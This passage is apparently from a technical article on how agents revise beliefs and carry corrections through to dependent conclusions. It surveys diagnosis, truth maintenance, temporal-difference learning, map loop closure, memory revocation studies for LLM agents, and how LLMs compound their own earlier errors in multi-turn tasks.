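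A further measurement usually rules out some diagnoses, but it can also create new ones. Reiter shows this with a device made of three multipliers and two adders. The device had four possible diagnoses, two predicting that a certain internal value would be 6 and two that it would be 4. The measured value was 5, which ruled out all four and produced four new diagnoses, each with three faults. An agent can work out the new diagnoses if it has kept its observations and its model of the device, but not if it has kept only its list of earlier diagnoses.

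The method also needs a fixed list of the components that might fail, as Reiter acknowledges, and it cannot find a fault in anything that isn't on the list. If both doors turn out to be unlocked and the light push strong enough, no diagnosis remains, and the robot has to consider something new, such as a box behind each door.

### Locked door or weak push?

Reiter notes that people usually prefer a diagnosis with a single fault, because they expect components to fail independently and two independent failures are less likely than one. This reasoning works when components are reliable. But doors are often locked, so if an agent fails to open two doors, it may be more likely that both are locked than that its push is too weak.

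De Kleer and Williams, whose work Reiter discusses, added probabilities to diagnosis for this reason. Suppose the robot puts the chance that its light push is too weak at 10%, and the chance that any given door is locked at 5% during the day and 80% at night. If it treats the two as independent, it can multiply their probabilities. For one failed push in the daytime, the chance that the door is locked and the push is strong enough is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The chance that the push is too weak and the door is unlocked is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095.

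| Failed pushes | Only the locks are to blame | Only the push is to blame | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One door, daytime | 0.045 | 0.095 | 2 to 1 for a weak push |
| Two doors, daytime | 0.002 | 0.090 | 40 to 1 for a weak push |
| One door, night | 0.720 | 0.020 | 36 to 1 for a locked door |
| Two doors, night | 0.576 | 0.004 | 144 to 1 for locked doors |

When the same two pushes fail, the more likely cause is the push during the day and the locks at night, even though a single fault in the push would explain both failures in either case.

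The result for two doors depends heavily on assuming that they are independent. If the caretaker always locks or unlocks them together, the robot learns nothing new about the cause from the second failed push, and the daytime odds stay at 2 to 1. It would learn more by pushing the same door harder. De Kleer and Williams also used their probabilities to choose the next measurement.

Probability and entrenchment can favour giving up different beliefs. The robot uses the general belief "a light push opens an unlocked door" all over the building, so by Gärdenfors's standard it should keep that belief and give up "the east door is unlocked". The daytime probabilities favour the opposite choice. But if the robot drops the general belief because of one failure, it loses a rule that works for most doors. It may do better to keep the rule and add an exception for the east door.

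### Adding a condition

This kind of repair is a completion, because the agent keeps a belief that was correct but incomplete and narrows the cases it applies to. Perotto's *Toward Sophisticated Agent-Based Universes* (2012) describes a learner called CALM (constructivist anticipatory learning mechanism) that tries this before giving up any belief. CALM starts without a model of its surroundings, sees only part of them, and has to learn while it acts.

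CALM stores what it learns as schemas. Each schema connects a context and an action to an expected result, and any element can be 1, 0 or #, which means undefined. Suppose a robot senses whether the weather is wet and whether it is daytime. It might begin with this schema:

- **Any weather, any time (#, #); light push:** the door opens.

If a push then fails on a wet day, CALM has three ways to bring the schema into line with what happened.

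The robot's first choice is to divide the schema by adding a relevant feature, here the weather, to the context. It would then expect the door to open in dry weather and stay shut in wet weather. Time of day remains undefined because the robot has no reason to include it.

When no sensed feature separates the successes from the failures, CALM assumes that the environment has a hidden property and adds an abstract element to represent it. The robot might infer that the door has two states, one in which a push works and one in which it doesn't, and try to learn what switches the door between them. Perotto reports that CALM solved a test called the flip problem this way.

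If that fails too, CALM weakens the expectation by changing the predicted result to #, so the robot no longer predicts what a push will do. This loses information but keeps the robot from relying on a prediction that may be wrong.

The order of these choices suits the environments Perotto designed CALM for. He assumes that most events in them follow fixed rules and that each event depends on only a few variables. An unexpected result there usually means that the agent has overlooked a condition. If some events are random, such as a door sometimes sticking, the same order leads the agent to look for causes that do not exist.

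*A Computational Constructivist Model as an Anticipatory Learning Mechanism*, Perotto's later account, presents CALM as an implementation of constructivism, the theory that children build their own understanding of the world by acting in it. *Anticipatory?*, a published commentary on that account, calls CALM only "trivially constructivist". It accepts that CALM may model how a learner abstracts from what it senses, but not that it models how a learner reflects on its own thinking. This objection concerns CALM as a theory of the mind, not its method of adding conditions.

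### When exceptions become excuses

An agent that can freely add conditions to its rules can explain away any failure. With ten yes-or-no features, a robot can distinguish 1,024 contexts. If it makes a separate rule for each context in which something went wrong, its rules will never contradict its records, but they will predict almost nothing about contexts it has not yet seen.

Coincidences make this worse when the agent has little data. Suppose a door fails at random, and the robot records 20 features that have nothing to do with it, each as likely to be present as absent. After four pushes and one failure, the chance that at least one feature matches the results perfectly is 93%. The robot might then conclude that the door sticks whenever the lift is on the third floor. After ten pushes and three failures, the chance of such a coincidence falls to 4%.

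One way to set a threshold, called minimum description length, is to add an exception only when it takes fewer bits to state than the failures it explains. To state an exception, the robot has to pick one of 20 features and say whether its presence or its absence causes trouble. That makes 40 possibilities, or about 5.3 bits. If the robot knows that one of four pushes failed, it needs only 2 bits to record which one, so the exception is longer than the record it would replace. If it knows that three of ten pushes failed, recording which three takes 6.9 bits, so the exception is shorter and worth adding.

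The robot can also test an exception on new cases. "The door sticks in wet weather" predicts that the door will open on the next dry day and resist a light push on the next wet one. If it does neither, the robot should doubt the exception. The robot can't test "The door opens unless something prevents it" this way, because it can tell that something prevented the door from opening only by seeing it stay shut. CALM's hidden properties risk being untestable for the same reason, since the agent infers them from the failures they are supposed to explain. The agent should keep a hidden state only if it helps with later predictions. If the robot thinks that a door has entered a state in which pushes don't work, a second push a minute later should usually fail as well. If the second push succeeds about as often as any other, the robot should remove the hidden state and accept that it cannot predict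 when the door will open.

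## Carrying a correction through to what was built on it

After the robot replaces "the east door is locked" with "the east door sticks", its store still contains the west route and the twelve-minute delivery estimate. Neither entry mentions a lock, so a search for statements that contradict "the east door sticks" will miss both. Similarly, editing a fact in a network's weights often leaves the fact's implications unchanged.

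After correcting a mistake, the agent can use a record of how it derived its conclusions to find the ones affected, or it can discard its conclusions and work them out again from the original evidence. A good record saves work, but any missing link leaves a mistake in place.

### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle developed a program called a truth maintenance system to keep such records at MIT in the late 1970s. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes it as an independent module that maintains beliefs for a problem-solving program. The problem solver draws conclusions, and the module stores a justification for each one, listing the beliefs it rests on. The module also labels each belief "in" (currently held) or "out" (not held). *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) explains that the module can revise these labels step by step when the agent withdraws an assumption.

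A justification can also depend on the absence of a belief. The robot might believe the door is locked because a push failed and it has no belief that the door opens. The table lists this justification and three that build on it, with the labels that apply after the robot sees the caretaker push the door open.

| Belief | Justifications | New label |
|---|---|---|
| The east door is locked | A push failed, and nothing shows that the door opens | Out |
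| For the east wing, take the west stairs | The east door is locked | Out |
| East-wing deliveries take twelve minutes | The robot takes the west stairs | Out |
| Leave no parcels outside the east door | (a) The east door is locked; (b) the caretaker wants the lobby kept clear | In |

The last belief survives because justification (b) does not depend on the lock. A robot that deleted every belief connected with "locked" would lose this belief too and start leaving parcels in the lobby.

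A lecture slide, *Truth-Maintenance Procedure*, sets out how the module arrives at these labels. Applied to the door, the steps are:

1. Add the new information, that the door opened. This invalidates the only justification for "locked".
2. List "locked" and everything that depends on it, directly or through other beliefs, and temporarily mark them all as undecided.
3. For each belief on the list, look for a valid justification that does not rest on the belief itself. If there is one, label the belief "in". Otherwise, label it "out" and pass the change on to whatever depends on it.
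4. If a belief marked as a contradiction ends up "in", trace the assumptions behind it and give one of them up.

The temporary marks prevent beliefs from supporting each other in a circle. Suppose the robot had also inferred from the lock that nobody uses the east door, and had then counted this as further evidence of a lock. If it checked each belief against the current label of the other, both would stay in forever.

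When a belief is "out", the module lacks that belief, and De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, stresses that this differs from believing its negation. If the robot had learned only that its arm was weak on Monday, "locked" would go out without "unlocked" coming in. The module also keeps beliefs that are out, with their justifications, so if the caretaker later locks the door, the west route can come back without new planning.

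De Kleer's own system labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. Let $L$ stand for "the east door is locked", $S$ for "the west stairs are clear" and $K$ for "the caretaker's request still stands". The labels are then:

- **Take the west stairs:** $\{L, S\}$
- **Deliveries take twelve minutes:** $\{L, S\}$
- **Leave no parcels outside the east door:** $\{L\}$ or $\{K\}$

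A belief holds if the agent currently accepts every assumption in at least one of the belief's sets. When the robot drops $L$, it still accepts $S$ and $K$, so the rule about parcels holds but the route does not. The robot can work this out without relabelling either belief. It can also check what would follow if the door were locked after all by running the same test on $L$, $S$ and $K$ together.

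The system records each contradiction as a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, which de Kleer calls a nogood. Nogoods are much like Reiter's conflict sets. Only beliefs that need every assumption in a nogood lose their support. The robot can keep exploring the consequences of each assumption separately until it finds out which is wrong. De Kleer wanted this for diagnosing faulty circuits, where a program has to compare predictions that contradict one another.

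These labels can become very large. If a conclusion needs ten premises, and each premise has two independent assumptions that could support it, the conclusion's label contains $2^{10}$ = 1,024 sets. DeCoste (1991) presents a version that avoids this growth by compressing a label, sometimes to a single assumption, but the system then answers queries more slowly.

Both designs depend on the problem solver to report its real reasons. The robot may have concluded that several doors were locked because it assumed that one failed push is enough evidence. Dropping that assumption reopens the question for all of them, provided the robot recorded it as a premise. If it recorded only the pushes, correcting its belief about the east door leaves its beliefs about the other doors unchanged.

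### Estimates learned from other estimates

A robot that learns by trial and error may store no sentences about doors, only a number for each place, such as how long it expects to wait further along. These numbers depend on one another too. Temporal-difference learning adjusts the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

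Here $V(s)$ is the estimate for the current state, $s'$ is the next state, $r$ is what the agent gained or lost on the way there, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The discount $\gamma$ can reduce the weight of the distant future, but is 1 in this example. The agent can learn before a trip is over, but an error in $V(s')$ spreads to the estimates for every state that leads to $s'$.

Suppose a corridor with ten marked points leads to a goods lift. At each point the robot stores the wait it expects at the lift. All ten estimates start at zero, but the actual wait is always ten minutes. With a step size of 0.5, the first trip raises the estimate at point 10, beside the lift, to five minutes. Point 9 stays at zero, because the robot adjusted it while the estimate at point 10 was still zero. On the second trip point 9 rises to 2.5 minutes, and the correction then moves back one point per trip. On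 the tenth trip it reaches point 1 and adds about half a second to the estimate there.

If the robot chooses between the lift and the stairs at point 1, it will keep choosing badly long after its estimate at the point beside the lift is nearly right. The table shows when the estimate at point 1 reaches five and nine minutes under different methods.

| Method | First change at point 1 | Five minutes | Nine minutes |
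|---|---|---|---|
| One-step rule | Trip 10 | Trip 19 | Trip 26 |
| Eligibility traces, $\lambda = 0.9$ | Trip 1 | Trip 3 | Trip 7 |
| Eligibility traces, $\lambda = 1$ | Trip 1 | Trip 1 | Trip 4 |
| Prioritized sweeping | Trip 1 | Trip 1 | Trip 4 |

An eligibility trace is a temporary mark on each state the agent has just visited. It starts at 1 and is multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ at each further step. When a prediction error occurs, the agent adjusts all marked states in proportion to their traces. With $\lambda = 0.9$, point 1 still has a trace of 0.39 when the robot reaches the lift, so the first trip raises its estimate to 1.9 minutes. With $\lambda = 1$ the traces do not fade, and all ten estimates rise to five minutes. But each estimate then also reflects every random delay on the rest of the trip, which makes it noisier.

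Traces correct estimates only for the places the robot passed on that trip. If a side corridor also leads to the lift, the estimates there stay wrong until the robot next goes that way. Prioritized sweeping avoids this by using a model of which states lead to which. When one estimate changes, the agent puts the states leading to it in a queue, ordered by how much their estimates would change, and recalculates the one at the top. In the table, the robot moves its estimate of the lift's wait halfway towards each observation, then needs ten calculations to update the estimates along the corridor. If it recalculated all ten points in order from point 1, it would need ten rounds, or 100 calculations, for the first change to reach point 1.

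The queue does much the same job as Doyle's list of dependent beliefs. It can also leave a well-supported estimate unchanged. If the stairs are already quicker at a junction, a longer wait for the lift doesn't change the best available time, so the correction doesn't spread beyond that junction.

Methods that spread corrections quickly also spread bad data just as quickly. If the lift jams once for an hour, one trip is enough for both of the faster methods in the table to add half an hour to estimates along the whole corridor.

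### Correcting a whole map at once

A robot that maps a building by counting wheel turns has a similar problem. It works out each position from the previous one, so a small error shifts everything it maps afterwards. It may not detect the error until it returns to a place it recognises. Roboticists call this recognition loop closure.

Suppose the robot drives around a square with four sides of 10 m. By its own reckoning it finishes 0.8 m east of its starting point, but its camera shows that it is exactly where it began. Moving only the final position would put the entire error in the last leg. If all four legs are equally uncertain, a better choice is the set of errors $e_i$ that minimises

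$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{4} e_i = 0.8$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of leg $i$. With equal variances, each leg receives 0.2 m. The first corner moves 0.2 m west, the second 0.4 m, the third 0.6 m and the finish 0.8 m. The squared errors add up to 0.16, compared with 0.64 if one leg takes them all.

If the third leg crossed a wet floor and has five times the variance of each of the others, it receives 0.5 m of the correction and the others receive 0.1 m each. Real mapping systems also have to correct headings. A turn that is wrong by one degree displaces the end of the next 10 m leg by about 17 cm. The errors therefore no longer simply add up, and the system has to repeat the calculation until the positions settle.

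When the robot corrects its path, it should also correct the positions of the things it saw along the way. If it stored a door as "three metres past the second corner", the door's position on the map shifts by 0.4 m with that corner. If it stored only the door's coordinates, they stay the same, and the door no longer lines up with the wall.

Closing the loop shows the total error but not where it arose. If the wheels slipped by 0.8 m only on the last leg, the three corners were already in the right places, and sharing the error equally among the legs moves them to the wrong ones. Further loops that cross the same legs can reveal where the error arose. If the robot has mistaken a similar-looking corner for its starting point, the same calculation distorts an accurate map.

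### Revoked records that still guide actions

A robot's route determines the links in its map, but an agent built on a language model stores summaries, plans and notes that often lack links to their sources. It may even keep using an entry that somebody has marked as wrong.

Many memory systems keep a contradicted record and mark it invalid, which preserves the history for audits. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark stops the record from influencing the agent. They gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement, such as a rule that one reviewer may approve a software release and a later rule forbidding this. An agent then asked an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran ten trials for each pairing of nine scenarios with nine language models.

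None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. When they had to infer the policy change from plain text, cognee, langmem and mem0 never recorded the revocation. Zep recorded it in six of the nine scenarios but did not pass that information to the application. Graphiti returned revoked records along with current ones, and so did mem0 after the experimenters switched off a filter that is normally on.

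On Graphiti and the altered mem0, the old policy ranked above its replacement in every scenario, possibly because old rules tended to be worded more absolutely. Agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Removing the records marked as superseded before the agent read them reduced this rate to zero. Telling the agent to ignore superseded facts reduced it only to 37.2%, because the agent received the text of both policies without the mark showing which one was superseded.

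The 43.1% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents fail. Rates in individual scenarios ranged from 0% to 94.4%, and mem0 with its normal filter produced no unsafe actions when the records carried the mark. The comparison of filters is more informative because the stored records and models stayed the same.

Shen and colleagues also examined what happens when an agent acts on a revoked policy and then stores its decision. The system files the decision as a new, valid record, even though it derives from the revoked policy. When the experimenters wrote such decisions directly into Graphiti, later agents took the unsafe action in 71.6% to 83.1% of runs. The filter was on in these runs, but it removed only the old policy and not the decisions derived from it.

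This happened less often when Graphiti processed the decisions in its usual way. It stored only 43 of the 358 and marked 21 of those as superseded. In the 22 runs where a decision was still active, the next agent acted unsafely 19 times. The first agent in these experiments had read without a filter. When Shen and colleagues filtered every agent's reading from the start, no agent acted unsafely, so switching the filter on later does not replace cleaning up what the agent has already stored.

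Having a second agent review the first gave little protection. Without a filter, the reviewer chose the unsafe action in 96.3% of the cases where the first agent had chosen it, even though the reviewer's question was worded separately. The rate was still 81.7% when the first agent stored no decision, because both agents were reading the same revoked policy.

Checking whether records are valid can remove sound ones. An early version of a guard built by Shen and colleagues treated the order of search results as evidence of which record was newer. On a system that supplied no dates, the guard withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, and the unsafe rate rose from 0% to 100%. The later version keeps both records and reports a conflict if it cannot determine which is older.

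### Withdraw, repair, republish

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, deal with the derived records directly. Their system needs a graph in which each stored item has links to the items it was made from. When a source turns out to be wrong, the system takes four steps:

1. **Withdraw.** It follows the links from the wrong entry and takes everything it reaches out of use. The robot would lose "the east door is locked", the west route and the twelve-minute estimate together.
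2. **Prepare repairs.** For each derived item, it looks for a way to make a replacement from the correction and whatever is still valid. It can recompute a stored result, rewrite a summary or retrain a skill. Items without enough remaining support stay out.
3. **Choose.** It selects the repairs that are worth their cost. It can repair an item only if it also repairs any affected items that the new version needs.
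4. **Check and republish.** It carries out the chosen repairs in order of dependence and returns each item to use only after tests. If one fails, everything that needs it stays out as well.

Withdrawing items before repairing them leaves the robot with no route to the east wing until the repair is finished. In the experiments, repairing items while they remained in use took about half as long, but the agent could act on any of the wrong items in the meantime.

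The choice in step 3 is an optimisation problem. If repair $i$ has value $w_i$ and cost $c_i$, the system maximises

$$\sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for a chosen repair and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a new route has a value of 1 and a cost of 4, and a new delivery estimate has a value of 5 and a cost of 1. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the route scores −0.2 by itself and looks like a waste. But the estimate scores 4.7 and needs the route, so the system should repair both. Zhao and colleagues prove that a standard graph algorithm, minimum cut, finds the best selection exactly. The values and costs have to come from somewhere else.

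Tests on records of tool use and on long agent tasks compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems. After a source was deleted, corrected or replaced by a new interface, the six systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available, while MemoRepair left none. MemoRepair's result follows from its design, because withdrawing everything the record of links reaches leaves nothing affected if that record is complete. Simply deleting all those items would also leave none.

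MemoRepair restored between 5.1% and 45.1% of the items it had some way to repair, depending on the benchmark and the type of change. The lowest figure came from deletions in the long tasks, where most derived items could not be remade without the deleted source, so a repair system can't make up for an agent that discards its evidence. MemoRepair restored 91.1% to 94.3% as many items as attempting every possible repair did, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

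The zero result also depends on a complete record. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and with 5% removed, 61.8% did. When a link is missing, the system can't find anything further along the chain. If the robot never recorded that the west route came from "locked", the system misses both the route and the twelve-minute estimate, even though the link between them is intact.

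### Finding dependencies nobody recorded

Most conversations do not come with such links. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, present StateGraph, which is designed to recover them. In their example, a user is free on Friday afternoon, and the agent plans a review for three o'clock. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. This contradicts the belief that the user is free, but the user does not mention the review.

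StateGraph first looks for pairs of beliefs that might depend on each other, using clues such as a shared task or the word "because". A language model then judges whether the second belief in each pair would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. If the second would fail, the dependency is strict. If it would become doubtful, or other evidence already supports it, the dependency is weak. If nothing would change, the two beliefs merely concern the same subject.

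When a belief fails, StateGraph invalidates a strictly dependent belief only if it finds no other support for that belief, as Doyle's system would. If a weakly dependent belief has no other support, StateGraph marks it as uncertain and does not go on to the beliefs that depend on it.

Wang and colleagues wrote 50 test cases, 40 of which contain consequences to find. They scored each system with F1, which combines the share of real consequences the system found with the share of its invalidations that were correct. They mainly compared results with those of CUPMem, the memory system that Chao and colleagues introduced with the STALE benchmark.

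| System | One step away | Two steps | Three or more | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 79.5 |
| CUPMem, as reimplemented by Wang and colleagues | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 | 64.3 |
| StateGraph without the "would it still hold?" test | – | – | – | 65.9 |
| StateGraph without the check for other support | – | – | – | 68.2 |

StateGraph wrongly invalidated 5.2% of sound beliefs. That share rose to 19.0% without the "would it still hold?" test and to 21.0% without the check for other support. Following every link does more harm than these checks fail to prevent, at least in cases written to include beliefs that should survive.

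These results are preliminary. Wang and colleagues used only one language model and only 10 or 15 cases at each depth, did no significance tests, and lost the record of how many runs they made. The model proposes the dependencies, judges them and looks for other support, so it may repeat the same misunderstanding at every stage. People find the judgement difficult too. Annotators agreed only moderately on the type of dependency, with a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

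StateGraph's search for candidate pairs found 62.5% of the dependencies in the test cases. The graphs differ from those in the MemoRepair experiments, so this figure can't be converted into a rate of surviving mistakes. But an agent that has to reconstruct its links this way can't match MemoRepair's rate of zero. Recording a dependency when the agent makes the inference, while its reasons are still available, should be much more reliable.

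### When reading the sources again is cheaper

An agent that still has its original documents could reread them for each task instead of relying on memory derived from them. In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) compared the two approaches using records from intensive care. An agent had to list a patient's medications after one document had been revoked or replaced. It either read the current documents each time or used a memory of extracted facts, which in some versions also included summaries. After a change, a "rebuild" version recomputed the entire memory, while a "local repair" version recomputed only what depended on the changed document.

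At the revision step, local repair used between a fifth and a tenth as many tokens as rebuilding. But on short records from patients that Chu had held back for testing, every version with a memory used at least twice as many tokens overall as re-reading. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, a case with a revoked document took 1,827 tokens with re-reading, 7,375 with local repair and 9,717 with a rebuild. The versions with a memory used more because the agent first had to build the memory, and the extracted facts and summaries were longer than the documents they came from.

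Chu writes the extra cost of memory after $k$ later uses as

$$\Delta C(k) = \Delta I + \Delta U_0 + \Delta R + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(U_{\text{mem},j} - U_{\text{reread},j}\big)$$

The first three terms are the extra tokens needed to build the memory, use it before the change and revise it. The sum compares the tokens needed for each later use. If memory also takes more tokens per use, no amount of reuse will make up for the extra tokens. This happened in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, record size and method that Chu ran for 20 uses. In the remaining one, memory saved 12.6 tokens per use but needed a fixed 8,213 extra tokens, so it would have taken about 652 uses to break even.

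Longer records changed the result. When Chu added laboratory results and nursing notes until the records reached about 10,000 tokens, the average total cost of memory fell below that of full re-reading after 2 to 14 uses. Part of this saving came from lost information, because at the two longest record sizes 225 of the 520 attempts to extract facts from the added documents hit a length limit and stopped early. Reading only the documents allowed for the medication task cost even less at every length, as expected, since all the added text came from sources not allowed for that task. The experiment does not show what happens when the relevant evidence itself grows long.

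No method listed a revoked drug in any of 288 uses, because all of them first removed the revoked document or the facts derived from it. Replacing a value was harder. When Chu changed the strength of one drug, re-reading gave the new value for all 13 patients with both models, while rebuilding and local repair gave it for 8 or 9. In every miss, the memory had the new value but the model left it out of its answer. However, re-reading omitted other drugs more often. In a later confirmatory run, none of the four main tests found a significant difference in how often the new value appeared.

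The study's main experiments used two small models of 7 billion parameters, and each comparison covered between 3 and 20 patients. It counted tokens rather than prices and weighted input and output tokens equally. Discounts for repeated input would favour re-reading, which sends the same documents each time. With Qwen and a 90% discount, none of the three memory methods became cheaper than full re-reading within 20 uses, even on the longest records.

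Re-reading also requires that the source still be available. Chu's agent could return to the hospital's documents at any time, but the robot cannot repeat Monday's push under the same conditions and has only its own record of it.

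## Correcting an error made earlier in the same task

A language model cannot take back what it has already written in a task. It writes one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the robot's language model begins a delivery by writing "the east door is locked, so I will plan around the west stairs". This guess is now part of the text the model continues, alongside the instructions and sensor readings. If the caretaker later writes "the door only sticks", the context has one line that contradicts the guess and perhaps ten based on it. The model may give the new line more weight, but the other ten remain in the context.

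### Answering before the facts are in

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions for programming, arithmetic and other tasks into short messages to test what happens when a task arrives in pieces. In one example, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before the user mentions the melting must then change its answer to five.

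Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. Across 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower than when the models received it all at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models given all the pieces in a single list kept 95.1% of their score on the original instruction. Scores fell even though models had more chances to succeed in the conversations, where a correct answer at any turn counted.

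The models' best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues found that models offered full solutions too early, assumed the missing details, and then relied on their own earlier answers. Two models that translated a document a few sentences at a time did not show this drop, probably because new sentences rarely make the earlier translation wrong.

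*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes this reading and attributes the drop to models misunderstanding users' intentions. It points out that the simulated users never objected when a model assumed something false, though a real user might. The experiment therefore shows how models cope when new facts only imply that an earlier answer was wrong, which is harder than responding to an explicit correction.

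### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A wrong answer late in a task may result from an earlier mistake rather than a new one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a test that separates the two. They gave models a dictionary that assigns each word a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they gave the model a word, and it had to add that word's number to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong.

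Sinha and colleagues then replaced each model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals. The more wrong totals the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The largest models were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse as errors increased. The researchers suggest this happens because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and a series of wrong totals is likely to be followed by another.

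The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, even when every earlier total was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those totals, so the models may have worked independently of the old errors without recognising them as errors.

It is less certain how much this matters outside arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed agent runs by hand and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of those on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 48% of those on ALFWorld, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. The difficulty of each step also seems to matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models can maintain a written counter that only goes up by one, but fail under the same conditions at the running sum, which requires a lookup and an addition each time.

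### Stating the correction

The simplest remedy is to add the right information to the conversation. On four of their tasks, Laban and colleagues had the user either repeat all the earlier information at every turn or restate the whole task at the end.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
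| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then everything restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating all the facts in a list recovered about half the loss. But GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list in a new conversation, so the earlier exchange was still lowering its score.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether models correct a mistake when told to look for one. They added false equations to mathematics questions, as a confused student might, and scored each model only on questions it had answered correctly without them. They also fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 solutions whose first step corrected the false equation. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

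| GPT-4o-mini | No false equation | False equation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.03 | 85.64 |
| Told to correct errors | 96.13 | 88.21 |
| Fine-tuned | 95.31 | 95.11 |
| Fine-tuned and told to correct errors | 95.71 | 95.68 |

The instruction recovered about a fifth of the loss. Fine-tuning recovered most of it, but the fine-tuned model did slightly worse on questions without a false equation.

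Small models could do worse with the instruction than without it. Llama 3.2 1B attempted a correction in 51.5% of cases when told to, up from 2.25%, but nearly all the additional corrections were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 40.7% to 26.8%.

Early corrections worked best. When Feng and colleagues inserted a true correction into the first reasoning step of Llama 3.2 11B, its accuracy with a false equation present rose from 38% to 77%. Without the false equation, accuracy was 88%. The benefit shrank as they moved the correction later, probably because the model had already built more steps on the mistake. For the 1B model, a true correction inserted after the first tenth of the steps could be worse than no correction.

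These mistakes came from the user, and models may have followed them as instructions. When Feng and colleagues explicitly told models to accept everything in the question, accuracy was similar to when they gave no instruction about errors. A model may therefore correct its own wrong guesses more readily than an error in a user's equation, but this experiment did not test that.

### Starting again with a summary

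Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one. They suggest first asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then pasting the result into the new conversation. Limiting the request to what the user has said is important, because a summary of the whole conversation could carry the model's own wrong guesses into the new one.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, measured the effect of leaving a model's earlier replies out of its context. On 48 arithmetic tasks revealed in pieces, GPT-4o-mini solved 69% with its replies included and 90% with only the user's messages. Mistral-7B went from 6% to 35%. With its replies included, Mistral-7B tended to keep requesting more information even after it had everything it needed. Llama 4 Scout went from 85% to 96%, but the difference was not statistically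 significant.

Şenol also ran 100-turn conversations in which models had to track changing quantities, such as warehouse stock. When models saw the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 0.6 at the start to about 0.1 by turn twenty. Replacing the history with a summary of the current state kept accuracy 0.52 to 0.59 higher. However, a separate program calculated the summary, which was always correct, so the result shows the most that a summary could achieve. An agent that writes its own summary may copy its mistakes into it, as happened with the metal pot in Choi and colleagues' episode.

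*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in real conversations, replacing a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often preserved the quality of its next answer while using about an eighth of the context. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' messages made sense without the earlier conversation.

Some tasks need the history. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy on their running sum by showing the model only its most recent turns, which works because the latest total replaces the earlier ones. If an agent repairing software saw only recent turns, it might lose the reason it rejected an earlier fix and try that fix again.

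### Going back to a saved point

Backtracking keeps the work done before the mistake. The agent saves its context at intervals, and when it discovers an error, it continues from the last save before the error. It should take back a short note of what it has learned, or it may make the same guess again. If the robot's model guessed at step 18 that the door was locked and discovered at step 20 that it wasn't, backtracking saves 17 steps compared with a restart. It would save almost nothing if the model had made that guess at step 2.

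An agent can restore its context this way, but it can't undo the effects of actions it has already taken. If the robot has already told the tenants that the east door is locked, it has to send them a correction.

The agent also has to work out where the mistake entered. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much a single reply matters, using Laban's test with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it was given the whole instruction at once. For each reply except the last, they replaced only that reply with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages and let the model answer them again.

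In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. On tasks marked simply right or wrong, 48.4% of the failed conversations contained a reply whose replacement led to success. Some of these successes may be luck, since each conversation had about six replays and models can give different answers when run again. On average, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation changed nothing.

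Across 2,973 conversations not selected for failure, replacing all the earlier replies raised scores by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some replies therefore seem to help and others to harm, which favours removing only the harmful ones. But Li and colleagues identified those by scoring the final answers, which an agent in the middle of a task cannot do. They present the method as a diagnosis and do not claim it is a remedy.

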